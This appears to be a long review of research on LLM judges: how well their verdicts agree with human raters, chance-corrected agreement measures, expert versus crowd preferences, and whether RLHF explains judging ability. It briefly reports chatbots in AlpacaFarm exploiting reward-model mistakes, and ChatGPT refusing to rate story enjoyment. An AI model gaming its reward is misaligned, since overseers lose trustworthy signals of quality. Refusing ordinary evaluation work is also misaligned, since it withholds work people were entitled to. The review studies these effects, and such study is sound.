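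Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 chatbots using LLM judges and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The best set-ups had rank correlations above 0.9. The team then looked only at pairs with similar Arena ratings, excluding those too close for the human votes to separate. Performance fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's instructions, it dropped by 25 points for pairs about 40 Arena rating points apart. A 40-point lead in the Arena means that voters prefer the higher-rated chatbot about 56% of the time.

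This is a serious limitation in practice, because developers often need to compare two versions of the same model. A judge validated on comparisons between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B has not been shown to work for that.

Unequal pairs may also be easier because judges recognise the better chatbot rather than the better reply. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on mathematics problems where one model's answer was right and the other's was wrong. Their accuracy depended strongly on which model was right. They did best when the right answer came from a much stronger model and worse when it came from a weaker one. Judges may therefore be responding partly to general signs of a capable model, such as fluent and orderly working, instead of checking the answer. If the same happens in open-ended chat, it explains some of the near-perfect agreement on unequal pairs.

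The figures depend on the test set, so they are poor general standards for judges, but researchers still use them that way. *MindTailor* (2026), which describes an emotional support system, compares its own judges' agreement with the rates of 63% and 81% that Zheng and colleagues found between people. Those rates came from different raters, questions and chatbots, so matching them is weak evidence that a judge is good enough to assess emotional support.

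More recent results also suggest that the MT-bench figure depends as much on the test as on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer models on the MT-bench votes. The models agreed with people in 79% to 85% of the comparisons where the person had picked a winner, so even much stronger models did not clearly improve on GPT-4's result. Results on newer data are less favourable. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five current models to judge 4,000 recent Arena battles, with the same rule for flipped verdicts. Their chance-corrected agreement with voters ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges, chatbots and requests all differed from those of 2023, so the study does not isolate the effect of closer competition, but it is a strong reason not to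 assume that the 2023 agreement rates still hold.

### What the tests could not show

The three main judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, had all received human feedback in training. No base model served as a judge; LLaMA-13B only supplied answers to be judged. The tests could therefore measure how closely trained assistants agreed with people, but not how much of that agreement would have existed without the feedback. Because all three judges had received feedback, its presence alone cannot explain why GPT-4 reached a decision more often than the other two.

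The closest thing to a comparison was a side experiment with Vicuna-13B, which had learned by imitating ChatGPT's replies and had no RLHF stage of its own. It was a very poor judge: depending on the prompt, it made the same choice only 11% to 16% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped, and 23% to 79% of its responses did not follow the required format. But Vicuna was also much less capable than GPT-4, and many of its failures came from not following the instructions, so the result does not show that it lacked human preferences.

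The researchers then trained Vicuna on 20,000 Arena votes to predict whether a voter would choose A, B or a tie. Excluding ties, it agreed with 85.5% of the test votes, close to GPT-4's 87%, but with ties included it agreed with only 56.8%. So training a weak judge to predict human votes can make it a fairly good one. This is close to training a reward model, so it does not test the RLHF hypothesis.

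Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety. A judge that agrees with people about travel posts may not agree with them about when a chatbot should refuse a request. The researchers also noted that their single measure of helpfulness combined accuracy, relevance and creativity, so when GPT-4 and a person reached the same verdict, it is unclear which of these qualities decided it.

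## What does agreement mean when people disagree with one another?

People who compare the same two replies often pick different winners, so no judge can agree with everyone. Researchers therefore usually compare how often an LLM judge agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

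The rate at which people agree with one another measures how consistent they are, not how good their judgments are. Careless raters agree less often, which makes their rate easier for a judge to match. In the extreme case, if everyone guessed between two replies, people would agree 50% of the time and any judge would match them. Even when a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, it can make different kinds of error. People tend to make different mistakes from one another, and these largely cancel out over many votes. A judge that always makes the same mistake in favour of the same chatbot will move that chatbot up the ranking, however many verdicts it gives.

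### Agreement by chance

Two judges who both give one answer most of the time will agree often, even if neither reads the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate the two would reach by guessing, each at their own usual rates.

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each mark 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable:

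| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Person: acceptable | 78 | 10 |
| Person: unacceptable | 10 | 2 |

The judge and the person agree on 80 of the 100 replies. Each accepts 88, so guessing at that rate would produce agreement of 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05. The judge rejects only two of the twelve replies that the person rejects. If both answers were equally common, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. This problem affects pairwise comparisons less, because showing the replies in random order keeps "A" and "B" about equally frequent.

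In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a task where taste hardly matters. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven LLM judges marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of reference answers. Human markers agreed with the majority verdict of their group 98.5% of the time. Some LLM judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but gave scores more than ten points away from the human scores.

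A judge that disagrees with people on fewer than 10% of a model's answers can't shift that model's score by more than ten points. If agreement is above 90% and a score still shifts by more than ten points, the agreement rate must be an average over several models, which can hide a model that the judge scores inaccurately. Llama 3 8B, for example, agreed with people well over 80% of the time overall, yet it accepted 83% of the answers from one version of Llama 2, when people accepted 57%.

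Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an early version of their paper but later replaced it with Scott's pi. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each judge's own rates of accepting and rejecting answers, so it penalizes a lenient judge less heavily. Scott's pi assumes that both judges share the same rates, the average of the two. If a person accepts 50 of 100 answers, and a judge accepts those 50 plus 40 that the person rejected, they agree on 60 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.20 but a pi of only 0.05. By this stricter measure, the three best judges scored 0.87 or 0.88, and people scored 0.96.

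A judge that agrees poorly with humans can still rank models well. A simple program that checked whether an answer contained one of the reference answers had a pi of just 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. The program was too strict with all nine, so their order hardly changed.

### People vary more than a single judge

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to let researchers study training on human feedback without paying people for every experiment. That required simulated raters who behaved like real ones. For comparison, they hired the 16 of 34 crowd workers who agreed with the team's own choices more than 70% of the time.

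A pool of 13 simulated raters matched the majority vote of three human workers 65% of the time. Another worker, whose vote was not counted in that majority, matched it 66% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%. Five of the simulated raters ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with various prompts. One GPT-4 prompt used alone did better than the whole pool, at 68%.

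Dubois and colleagues nevertheless rejected single prompts for their simulator because the answers were too uniform. The team measured how often one answer differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The figure was about 35% for people. It was about 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt, partly because the team had set the model to give the most repeatable answers possible. The pool of 13 reached 26%. For training, the team also flipped a quarter of the pool's answers at random, which raised the figure to 43%.

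When the team trained chatbots on human votes, the chatbots improved for a while and then got worse, because they had begun to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Training on votes from the noisy pool reproduced that decline, but training on votes from the single GPT-4 prompt, which lacked the pool's spread, did not. A researcher relying on the single prompt would have concluded that training could safely go on for much longer.

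However, training on the uniform judge's verdicts produced a better chatbot than training on the noisy pool's. People preferred the chatbot trained on the uniform judge's verdicts to Davinci003 in 50% of comparisons, up from 44% before that training. The figure was 43% for the chatbot trained on the noisy pool's verdicts and 55% for one trained on real human votes. Agreement with the majority is therefore the right target for predicting which reply most people would choose, but not for predicting how a crowd of people would behave.

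### How pooled ratings can flatter a judge

Researchers often combine several people's ratings of an item into one label, such as the median, and treat it as the correct answer. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects comparisons between judges and people in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change). The same statistical problem would arise in open-ended chat, which these datasets don't include.

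Pooling cancels out individual quirks. A judge compared with the pooled label therefore has a steadier target than a person compared with another person. For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues left out one person at a time and measured that person's agreement with the median of the rest. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for rating scales and any number of raters:

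| What people and the judge rated | Judge and pooled label | People and one another | Left-out person and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code (Mistral Large) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well a commit message gives the reason for a change (GPT-4) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, for the half of messages that people disputed most | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The judge scores higher than people's agreement with one another in every row. Compared with the left-out person, it scores lower in the first two rows, and its lead in the third is too small to distinguish from chance. The first row is also uncertain because it covers only 124 pieces of code. Across all nine comparisons in the study, though, the best judge from the original research scored below the left-out person. Using people's agreement with one another as the standard favors the judge, while the earlier comparison with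 majority votes on MT-bench favored the raters.

Even the fairer comparison is misleading when researchers select the items on which people disagreed. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the left-out person by 0.43. He et al. put one human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human "judge" had a similar lead, of 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries against the same two raters. Selecting items because two people disagreed guarantees that those two will look inconsistent on them, so almost any third party looks better. A claim that LLM judges outperform people on hard cases is weak without a check of this kind.

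The team also proposed a single score that gives more weight to items on which people largely agree. Random scoring gets 0 and a typical human rater gets 1. GPT-4 came close to a human rater on commit messages, scoring 0.75 and 0.87 on the two criteria, but GPT-4-turbo was far from one on code summaries, scoring between 0.29 and 0.66.

### A test for replacing a rater

None of these measures defines how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a procedure with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items.

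1. Leave out one rater. On each item, check how many of the remaining raters gave the same answer as the left-out person, and how many gave the same answer as the model.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, to reflect the higher cost of human work, and test whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
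4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This solves the problem of unequal targets, because the model and the left-out person are compared with the same remaining raters. The allowance makes the test more lenient. Suppose the person does at least as well as the model on 80% of items, and the model does at least as well as the person on 76%. With an allowance of ten points, the model has to beat only 70%, so it can pass while being slightly worse than the person it would replace.

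Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. That is encouraging, but with so many combinations, it is much easier for at least one to pass than for a particular judge chosen in advance.

The test also needs the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether the ratings then agree less. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. The method still needs more than one human rating per item, so it can't be applied to Chatbot Arena's single votes. Both tests also compare the model only with the raters the researchers recruited.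 If those raters were careless or had unusual tastes, a pass shows only that the model's ratings resemble theirs.

### Whose preferences does a judge match?

The choice of raters can change the result considerably. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six chatbots. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These were probably the easier cases, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all the comparisons. The results for MT-bench were similar, with its creators and the experts they recruited naming opposite winners on 8.5% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous.

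Jha then had three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, judge 2,500 of the MultiPref comparisons. All three sided more with the crowd:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The table covers only comparisons on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. When Jha counted all comparisons, the differences shrank to between two and four points, and for two of the judges the margin of error around the difference extended to zero. The judges consistently lean towards the crowd, but only slightly.

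The judges may lean towards the crowd because they picked up its tastes in post-training, a possibility that bears directly on the RLHF hypothesis. Developers of open-weight models typically collect preference data from paid crowd workers rather than screened experts. Jha did not test this explanation, which would have required knowing what data the three models had learned from. An earlier explanation, based on noise in the labels, had already failed because it predicted that more consistent judges would lean further towards the crowd, but they leaned less.

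The choice of voters may matter little for a short ranking. Experts and crowd workers put MultiPref's six chatbots in the same order. But Jha estimates that with ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range, the chance of at least one changing places would be 86%.

In specialist fields the gap between groups is wider. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same replies, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert. Members of the public then did the same task:

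| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists and GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists and GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists and one another | 75% | 72% |
| Public and GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Public and GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

With 25 questions per field, four points equal one question, so the effect of the expert instruction is very uncertain. The gap between specialists and the public is larger and appears in both fields, and the written reasons help explain it. Specialists objected to advice they considered wrong or harmful, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and tended to favour the more detailed reply, whereas psychologists worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a client.

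Szymanski and colleagues suggest that RLHF is partly responsible, because most leading models learn from the preferences of lay people. Their results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if the judge simply lacks clinical knowledge, since it would then miss the same errors as lay people do, whatever feedback it received in training.

### Votes without a settled preference

All of this assumes that a vote expresses a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes that assumption, drawing on decades of research into surveys and decision-making. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Other people form a preference only when asked, from whatever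 the question brings to mind, and a different wording can produce a different answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

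The team sorted 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the exchanges were identical, by likely cause. They attributed 25 to a lack of real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Those proportions don't show how common such votes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their large differences and classified them by their own reading.

Inconsistency of this kind does not always average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

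If many votes express no settled preference, a judge's agreement with them does not show that it tracks what people want. How serious this is depends on what drives the votes. Purely random votes can't produce high agreement, because any judge would match only about half of them. Suppose 30% of votes are random and the other 70% always favour the better reply. A judge that always picks the better reply would match 85% of votes, while two voters would agree with each other only about 75% of the time. Random votes lower the judge's agreement rate, but they lower the human agreement rate used as a benchmark even more.

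Votes that follow a superficial cue are a bigger problem. If people with no real view tend to choose the more confident reply, and the judge does too, agreement will be high even though neither has assessed the content. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Their evidence also comes from numerical ratings, many of them about harm, and choosing between two replies is a more concrete task. The objection therefore applies more to close comparisons and questions of value than to easy comparisons of ordinary chat.

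A defender of LLM judges can reply that a stand-in for voters only has to predict votes. A developer who wants to know how a new chatbot will rank in Chatbot Arena needs to know which replies visitors will choose, not whether they would choose the same ones next week. The objection doesn't rule out the RLHF hypothesis either, since a model could learn people's passing reactions from feedback just as it could learn their lasting preferences.

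A judge can be defended as a forecast of people's votes, but this defense gives up part of what Zheng and colleagues claimed. They wanted judges to approximate human preferences so that developers could build assistants that serve people better, and a forecast of votes helps with that only as far as the votes reflect what people value. Also, if a change in wording or layout would alter the votes, a judge validated on one website may fail on another. Researchers could measure the size of this problem by asking some people to judge the same pair of answers twice, some weeks apart. If people often reverse their own choices, a high agreement rate is weak evidence of what they prefer.

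## Is human feedback what makes a model a good judge?

Human feedback may help, but large base models can often pick the better of two replies without it. Small base models judge badly, and their post-trained versions usually do better. That improvement is consistent with the RLHF hypothesis but also with other explanations, because post-training teaches a model more than just what people prefer.

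### What else could explain the agreement

A model might judge well without human feedback because of its general ability, or because it learned human opinions from its pretraining text. Predicting reviews and forum arguments well requires predicting what people would approve of.

Instruction following could account for much of the difference between base models and assistants. A base model may have the information it needs for a good verdict but continue the judging prompt with something else. Any training that taught it to answer the question would then make it look like a better judge. A model may also favour text that resembles its training data. Developers select much of that data for quality, so this bias would often match people's votes.

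| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | Adding preference training to an otherwise identical model raises its agreement with people, especially with the group whose votes it learned from |
| General ability | More capable models agree more with people, with or without feedback, most clearly when a reply can be right or wrong |
| Opinions in pretraining text | Base models judge well if the prompt suits them, and models with different pretraining keep different preferences after the same feedback |
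| Instruction following | Base models fail mainly because they don't carry out the judging task, and imitation training fixes most of this |
| Familiarity | The probability a model gives to a reply predicts people's ratings about as well as its verdict does |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A larger base model is usually more capable and has also learned more about human opinion. RLHF teaches preferences but also improves instruction following, so a better result from an RLHF-trained judge is not enough to show that it learned what people like.

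### Base models choosing between two replies

Some of the best evidence that judging doesn't require RLHF predates MT-bench. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) planned to train Anthropic's chatbot to avoid harm using a language model's votes about harm instead of human votes. They first checked whether language models could identify the better reply.

Their test had 438 pairs of replies. The researchers had written and ranked 221 of them for an earlier project, but models could already get well over 90% of those right. So the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle kinds of harm. In some of these, an evasive reply was worse than a harmless, helpful one.

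The team compared reward models with language models as judges. The reward models had learned from several hundred thousand human comparisons and gave each reply a score. For the language models, the researchers presented the two replies as options A and B and compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". This format suits a base model because it doesn't have to write a usable verdict.

The language models improved with size and came close to the reward models trained on human feedback. From this trend, Bai and colleagues expected models with more than 52 billion parameters, larger than any they tested, to be competitive with them. Reasoning step by step before answering improved the larger models' accuracy considerably, and averaging over five attempts improved it a little more.

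It is less clear whether the step-by-step results came from base models. The main chart's caption describes the language models as pretrained, but the text says the judge was either a pretrained model or one trained with RLHF to be helpful. When the team later used step-by-step reasoning to produce training labels, it chose the RLHF-trained model because its written reasoning was usually better. The evidence for base models is therefore strongest where they chose directly between A and B.

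An appendix adds a test without human feedback, using crowd workers' judgments as the standard. The models had to classify an assistant's behavior as harmful or not in 254 conversations that two people had rated at the same extreme of a harmfulness scale. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning both improved accuracy significantly.

These tests are limited evidence that base models share human preferences. The researchers wrote each of the 438 pairs with one answer intended to be better, so the main test measures how often a model agrees with that one team. The multiple-choice format also gave the model a principle to apply, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Applying a stated standard may be easier than predicting, without one, which reply voters will prefer.

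Bai and colleagues also had a base model compare 182,831 pairs of replies for harmlessness, then trained a new reward model on these labels together with human votes on helpfulness. Crowd workers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human votes about harm. But the workers in this final test had instructions to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the people who supplied the older votes did not. Some of the improvement probably comes from this change in instructions rather than from better labels.

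### Stories by people and by GPT-2

Another early experiment seems to favour RLHF, because the judges that agreed with people included the most heavily post-trained models. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, collected 200 stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum and had GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, write 200 more from the same prompts. Three English teachers and four language models rated every story from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

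The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the human-written stories:

| Judge | Grammar | Cohesion | Enjoyment | Relevance to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| T0 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| text-curie-001 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.27 |

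The teachers clearly preferred the human-written stories, as did text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. T0 and text-curie-001 showed no clear preference. T0 was trained to follow instructions on a mixture of tasks, so its failure suggests that instruction training alone does not produce a good judge.

But the four models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of human feedback. The three OpenAI models descend from GPT-3, and text-davinci-003 is a stronger model than text-curie-001. Chiang and Lee classify both as versions of InstructGPT, which they describe as trained with RLHF. If that description is right for text-curie-001, human feedback was not enough to let it tell the two sets of stories apart. Otherwise, the two models differ in both feedback and capability, and either could explain the result. T0 and ChatGPT also differ in starting model, data and instruction training, so comparing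 them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either. The experiment also did not test a base model as a judge.

Preferring human-written stories to GPT-2's is a fairly easy test. Chiang and Lee also measured how closely text-davinci-003 and the teachers agreed on the ranking of individual stories, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of stories two judges put in the same order. Tau was between 0.12 and 0.22 for grammar, cohesion and enjoyment, and about 0.4 for relevance. A model can therefore recognise the stronger set of stories while agreeing only weakly with readers about which stories in that set are best.

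ChatGPT's behaviour did show signs of its post-training. It sometimes refused to rate how enjoyable a story was, on the grounds that an AI cannot experience enjoyment. It also tended to rate violent or impolite stories low on enjoyment, which Chiang and Lee attribute to its training to give safe replies. If they are right, training a model to write in a certain way can influence how it judges. The RLHF hypothesis depends on this kind of transfer, but here it may have made ChatGPT less like human judges, since many readers enjoy violent stories.

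### Do judges favour familiar text?

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, start from the expectation that RLHF makes models agree with people. They asked whether LLM judges follow their instructions or just favour text like the high-quality data used in post-training. To find out, they compared the judges' scores with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

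perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each piece of text)

Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. If familiarity explains good judging, perplexity should predict human ratings even when the model isn't prompted to judge.

The team used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. For criteria about the content and style of the writing, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. But the result varied a lot between criteria:

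| Criterion | Perplexity | Prompt asking only for overall quality | Prompt with full scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Insightfulness | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Familiarity therefore predicts human ratings of a text's surface fairly well, but ratings of other qualities less well. It was almost useless for groundedness in one set of conversations, where its correlation with human ratings was between 0.01 and 0.11 for four open models. The scores GPT-4 Turbo gave when prompted had a correlation of about 0.36.

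The models differed much more in how well they judged whether a solution was logically correct. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 Turbo gave bad solutions low scores, while the others mostly rated them as very good. Differences in general ability would explain this pattern, because a judge that can't solve a problem will struggle to see that an answer is wrong. But GPT-4 Turbo's post-training also differed from the others', so human feedback may have contributed.

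More detailed instructions made little difference to the strongest judge. Naming the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation from 0.41 to 0.47, and adding a full scoring guide left it at 0.47. That is well above the highest average for perplexity, 0.33. The team reports no perplexity results for GPT-4 Turbo, so the two methods can't be compared within that model.

The perplexity result also can't show that pretraining is enough. Murugadoss and colleagues don't label their models as base or post-trained, but they call two of them fine-tuned and ask nearly all of them to follow scoring instructions, so most or all were probably post-trained. Such a model can give a reply high probability because the base model already did or because RLHF raised it. Either could explain a match between the model's probabilities and people's preferences. Measuring perplexity with the matching base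 models would help separate the two explanations.

### A reward function inside a base model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and argue that training on text prediction already gives a model a standard for judging replies. Their argument has four steps:

1. Treat the training text as the work of an expert who chooses words to maximise some unknown reward, with some randomness.
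2. Look for the reward that best explains those choices. Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning.
3. In the version of the problem that Li and colleagues use, the best solution is the one that makes the expert's text as probable as possible. Text prediction has the same aim, so a trained language model already contains a solution.
4. Recover the reward from the model's probabilities.

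For a complete reply, the last step gives:

r(x,y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

Here α sets the scale and V(x) depends only on the request. V(x) cancels when two replies to the same request are compared, so the reply with the higher reward is the more probable one. The implied reward from RLHF instead measures how much training has changed a reply's probability.

The theory also applies when a model is prompted for a verdict. If the prompt consists of a question, an answer and the words "Is the answer correct?", the reward for replying "Yes" is the log-probability the model assigns to that reply, apart from the cancelling term. On this view, a base model can judge because it predicts what the writers of its training text would have said about the answer. This is a more precise version of the idea that models learn human opinions in pretraining.

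The weak point is the first step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states the assumption behind it, which is that the training data consist of near-optimal expert demonstrations. This is plausible for carefully chosen example replies but much less so for web text, where a common answer may be a bad one. The derivation also assumes that all replies have the same length. Because real replies vary in length, the plain formula tends to favour short ones.

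Li and colleagues prove that the recovered probability of preferring one reply to another differs from the expert's true probability by at most αHε/2, where H is the reply's length in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model predicts) and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. If α is 1, a 500-token reply and an error of 0.01 give a limit of 2.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit is uninformative in this case.

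The team reports that its method outperformed prompted judges and could beat reward models trained on human labels. But Chen and colleagues found that plain probabilities predict preferences poorly, and Razin and colleagues found implied rewards too sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues count models trained by imitation as base models. Success with one of those models would suggest that a judge doesn't need preference votes, but not that it can do without post-training.

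### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version removes many of the differences that complicate the story experiment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The paper mainly studied how much of people's preferences anyone can put into words. An LLM judge scored texts on written criteria, such as whether every step in a proof was justified, and a second model used those scores to predict which texts people had chosen.

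The comparison used 24 criteria for each of three tasks: predicting which papers an AI conference accepted, which public comments on proposed US regulations received a response, and which Reddit stories attracted upvotes. The researchers also mixed in scrambled texts, made by shuffling the words of real ones. A competent judge should give real texts higher scores.

The results for Gemma were as follows. Each figure is the chance that the better item ranks above the worse one, so guessing would give 0.50:

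| Task | Real above scrambled text: base | Real above scrambled text: post-trained | Chosen above unchosen text: base | Chosen above unchosen text: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Public comments | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stories | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The post-trained version predicted people's choices better in all three tasks, but Spangher and colleagues do not attribute the difference to what post-training taught the model about people's preferences. In every task, the base model scored below the 0.80 they required on the scrambled texts. It could not apply the criteria at all, so the improvement combines learning to act as a judge with anything the model learned about good papers or stories.

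The base model could not tell real public comments from shuffled words, yet its scores still helped to predict which comments got a response. The second model, which made those predictions, was probably using some pattern in the scores other than a sound judgment of quality.

The Llama pair's results were even harder to interpret when the models wrote out their scores. The base version gave only 0 or 10. The post-trained version gave the same score to 67% of public comments, 82% of papers and 95% of stories.

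Poor prompts might have held the base models back, so the team rewrote the instructions separately for each judge, without using people's choices. The post-trained Gemma still led its base model by 0.10 on papers, 0.06 on comments and 0.07 on stories, while Llama's leads were 0.06, 0.05 and about zero. Better instructions did not close most of the gaps, but the base models may still have had basic difficulty with the task.

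This does not contradict the Constitutional AI result. Bai and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and asked them to choose between two options, which is simpler than scoring a text on 24 criteria. Base models may need a certain size, or an easier question, before their judgments reflect what they know.

Spangher and colleagues' results also show that training on reviewers' own decisions can improve predictions. With optimised prompts, the best judge in the study, a model of 31 billion parameters, reached 0.69 on conference papers. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on past accept-or-reject decisions, reached 0.78, so it learned something about reviewers' choices that the larger judge's scores did not capture. But this does not test the RLHF hypothesis, because the smaller model learned to predict those decisions directly, much like a reward model.

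A more informative comparison would use three versions of the same open model: the base model, the version after imitation training and the version after preference training. If agreement with people rose mainly after imitation training, instruction following would be the better explanation. A rise after preference training would support the human feedback explanation, provided that people cast the preference votes and the training included no judging tasks.

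### The same votes with different starting models

If human votes alone determined a model's preferences, two models trained on the same votes should have the same preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reward models, the part of RLHF that learns from people's votes.

Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same votes. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

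Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, and those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. This general pattern held across 54 variations of the question. The same split appeared in the probabilities of a Llama and a Gemma model that had received only pretraining.

They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same votes and settings, and tested them every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never disappeared. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of this difference. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

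This is good evidence that preferences a model had before feedback training can survive it. The votes also had an effect, bringing the models closer together. A reward model's scores therefore reflect both the voters' preferences and those of the model it started from, and a chatbot trained on those scores can pick up both.

The experiment differs from ordinary judging because it used reward models rather than prompted judges, and its one-word answers to questions about values leave out most of what people consider when they compare chatbot replies. The starting models in the training experiment had also already been post-trained, although the pretrained versions showed the same split.

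### An experiment that could settle the question

The reverse experiment would test the RLHF hypothesis more directly, by keeping the starting model the same and changing the votes:

1. Take one base model and teach it to follow instructions by imitation, without any examples of judging.
2. Ask two groups with different preferences to vote on the same pairs of replies.
3. Use RLHF to train one copy of the model on each group's votes, and keep a third copy without preference training.
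4. Prompt all three copies to judge new pairs on which the groups disagree, and count how often each copy sides with each group.

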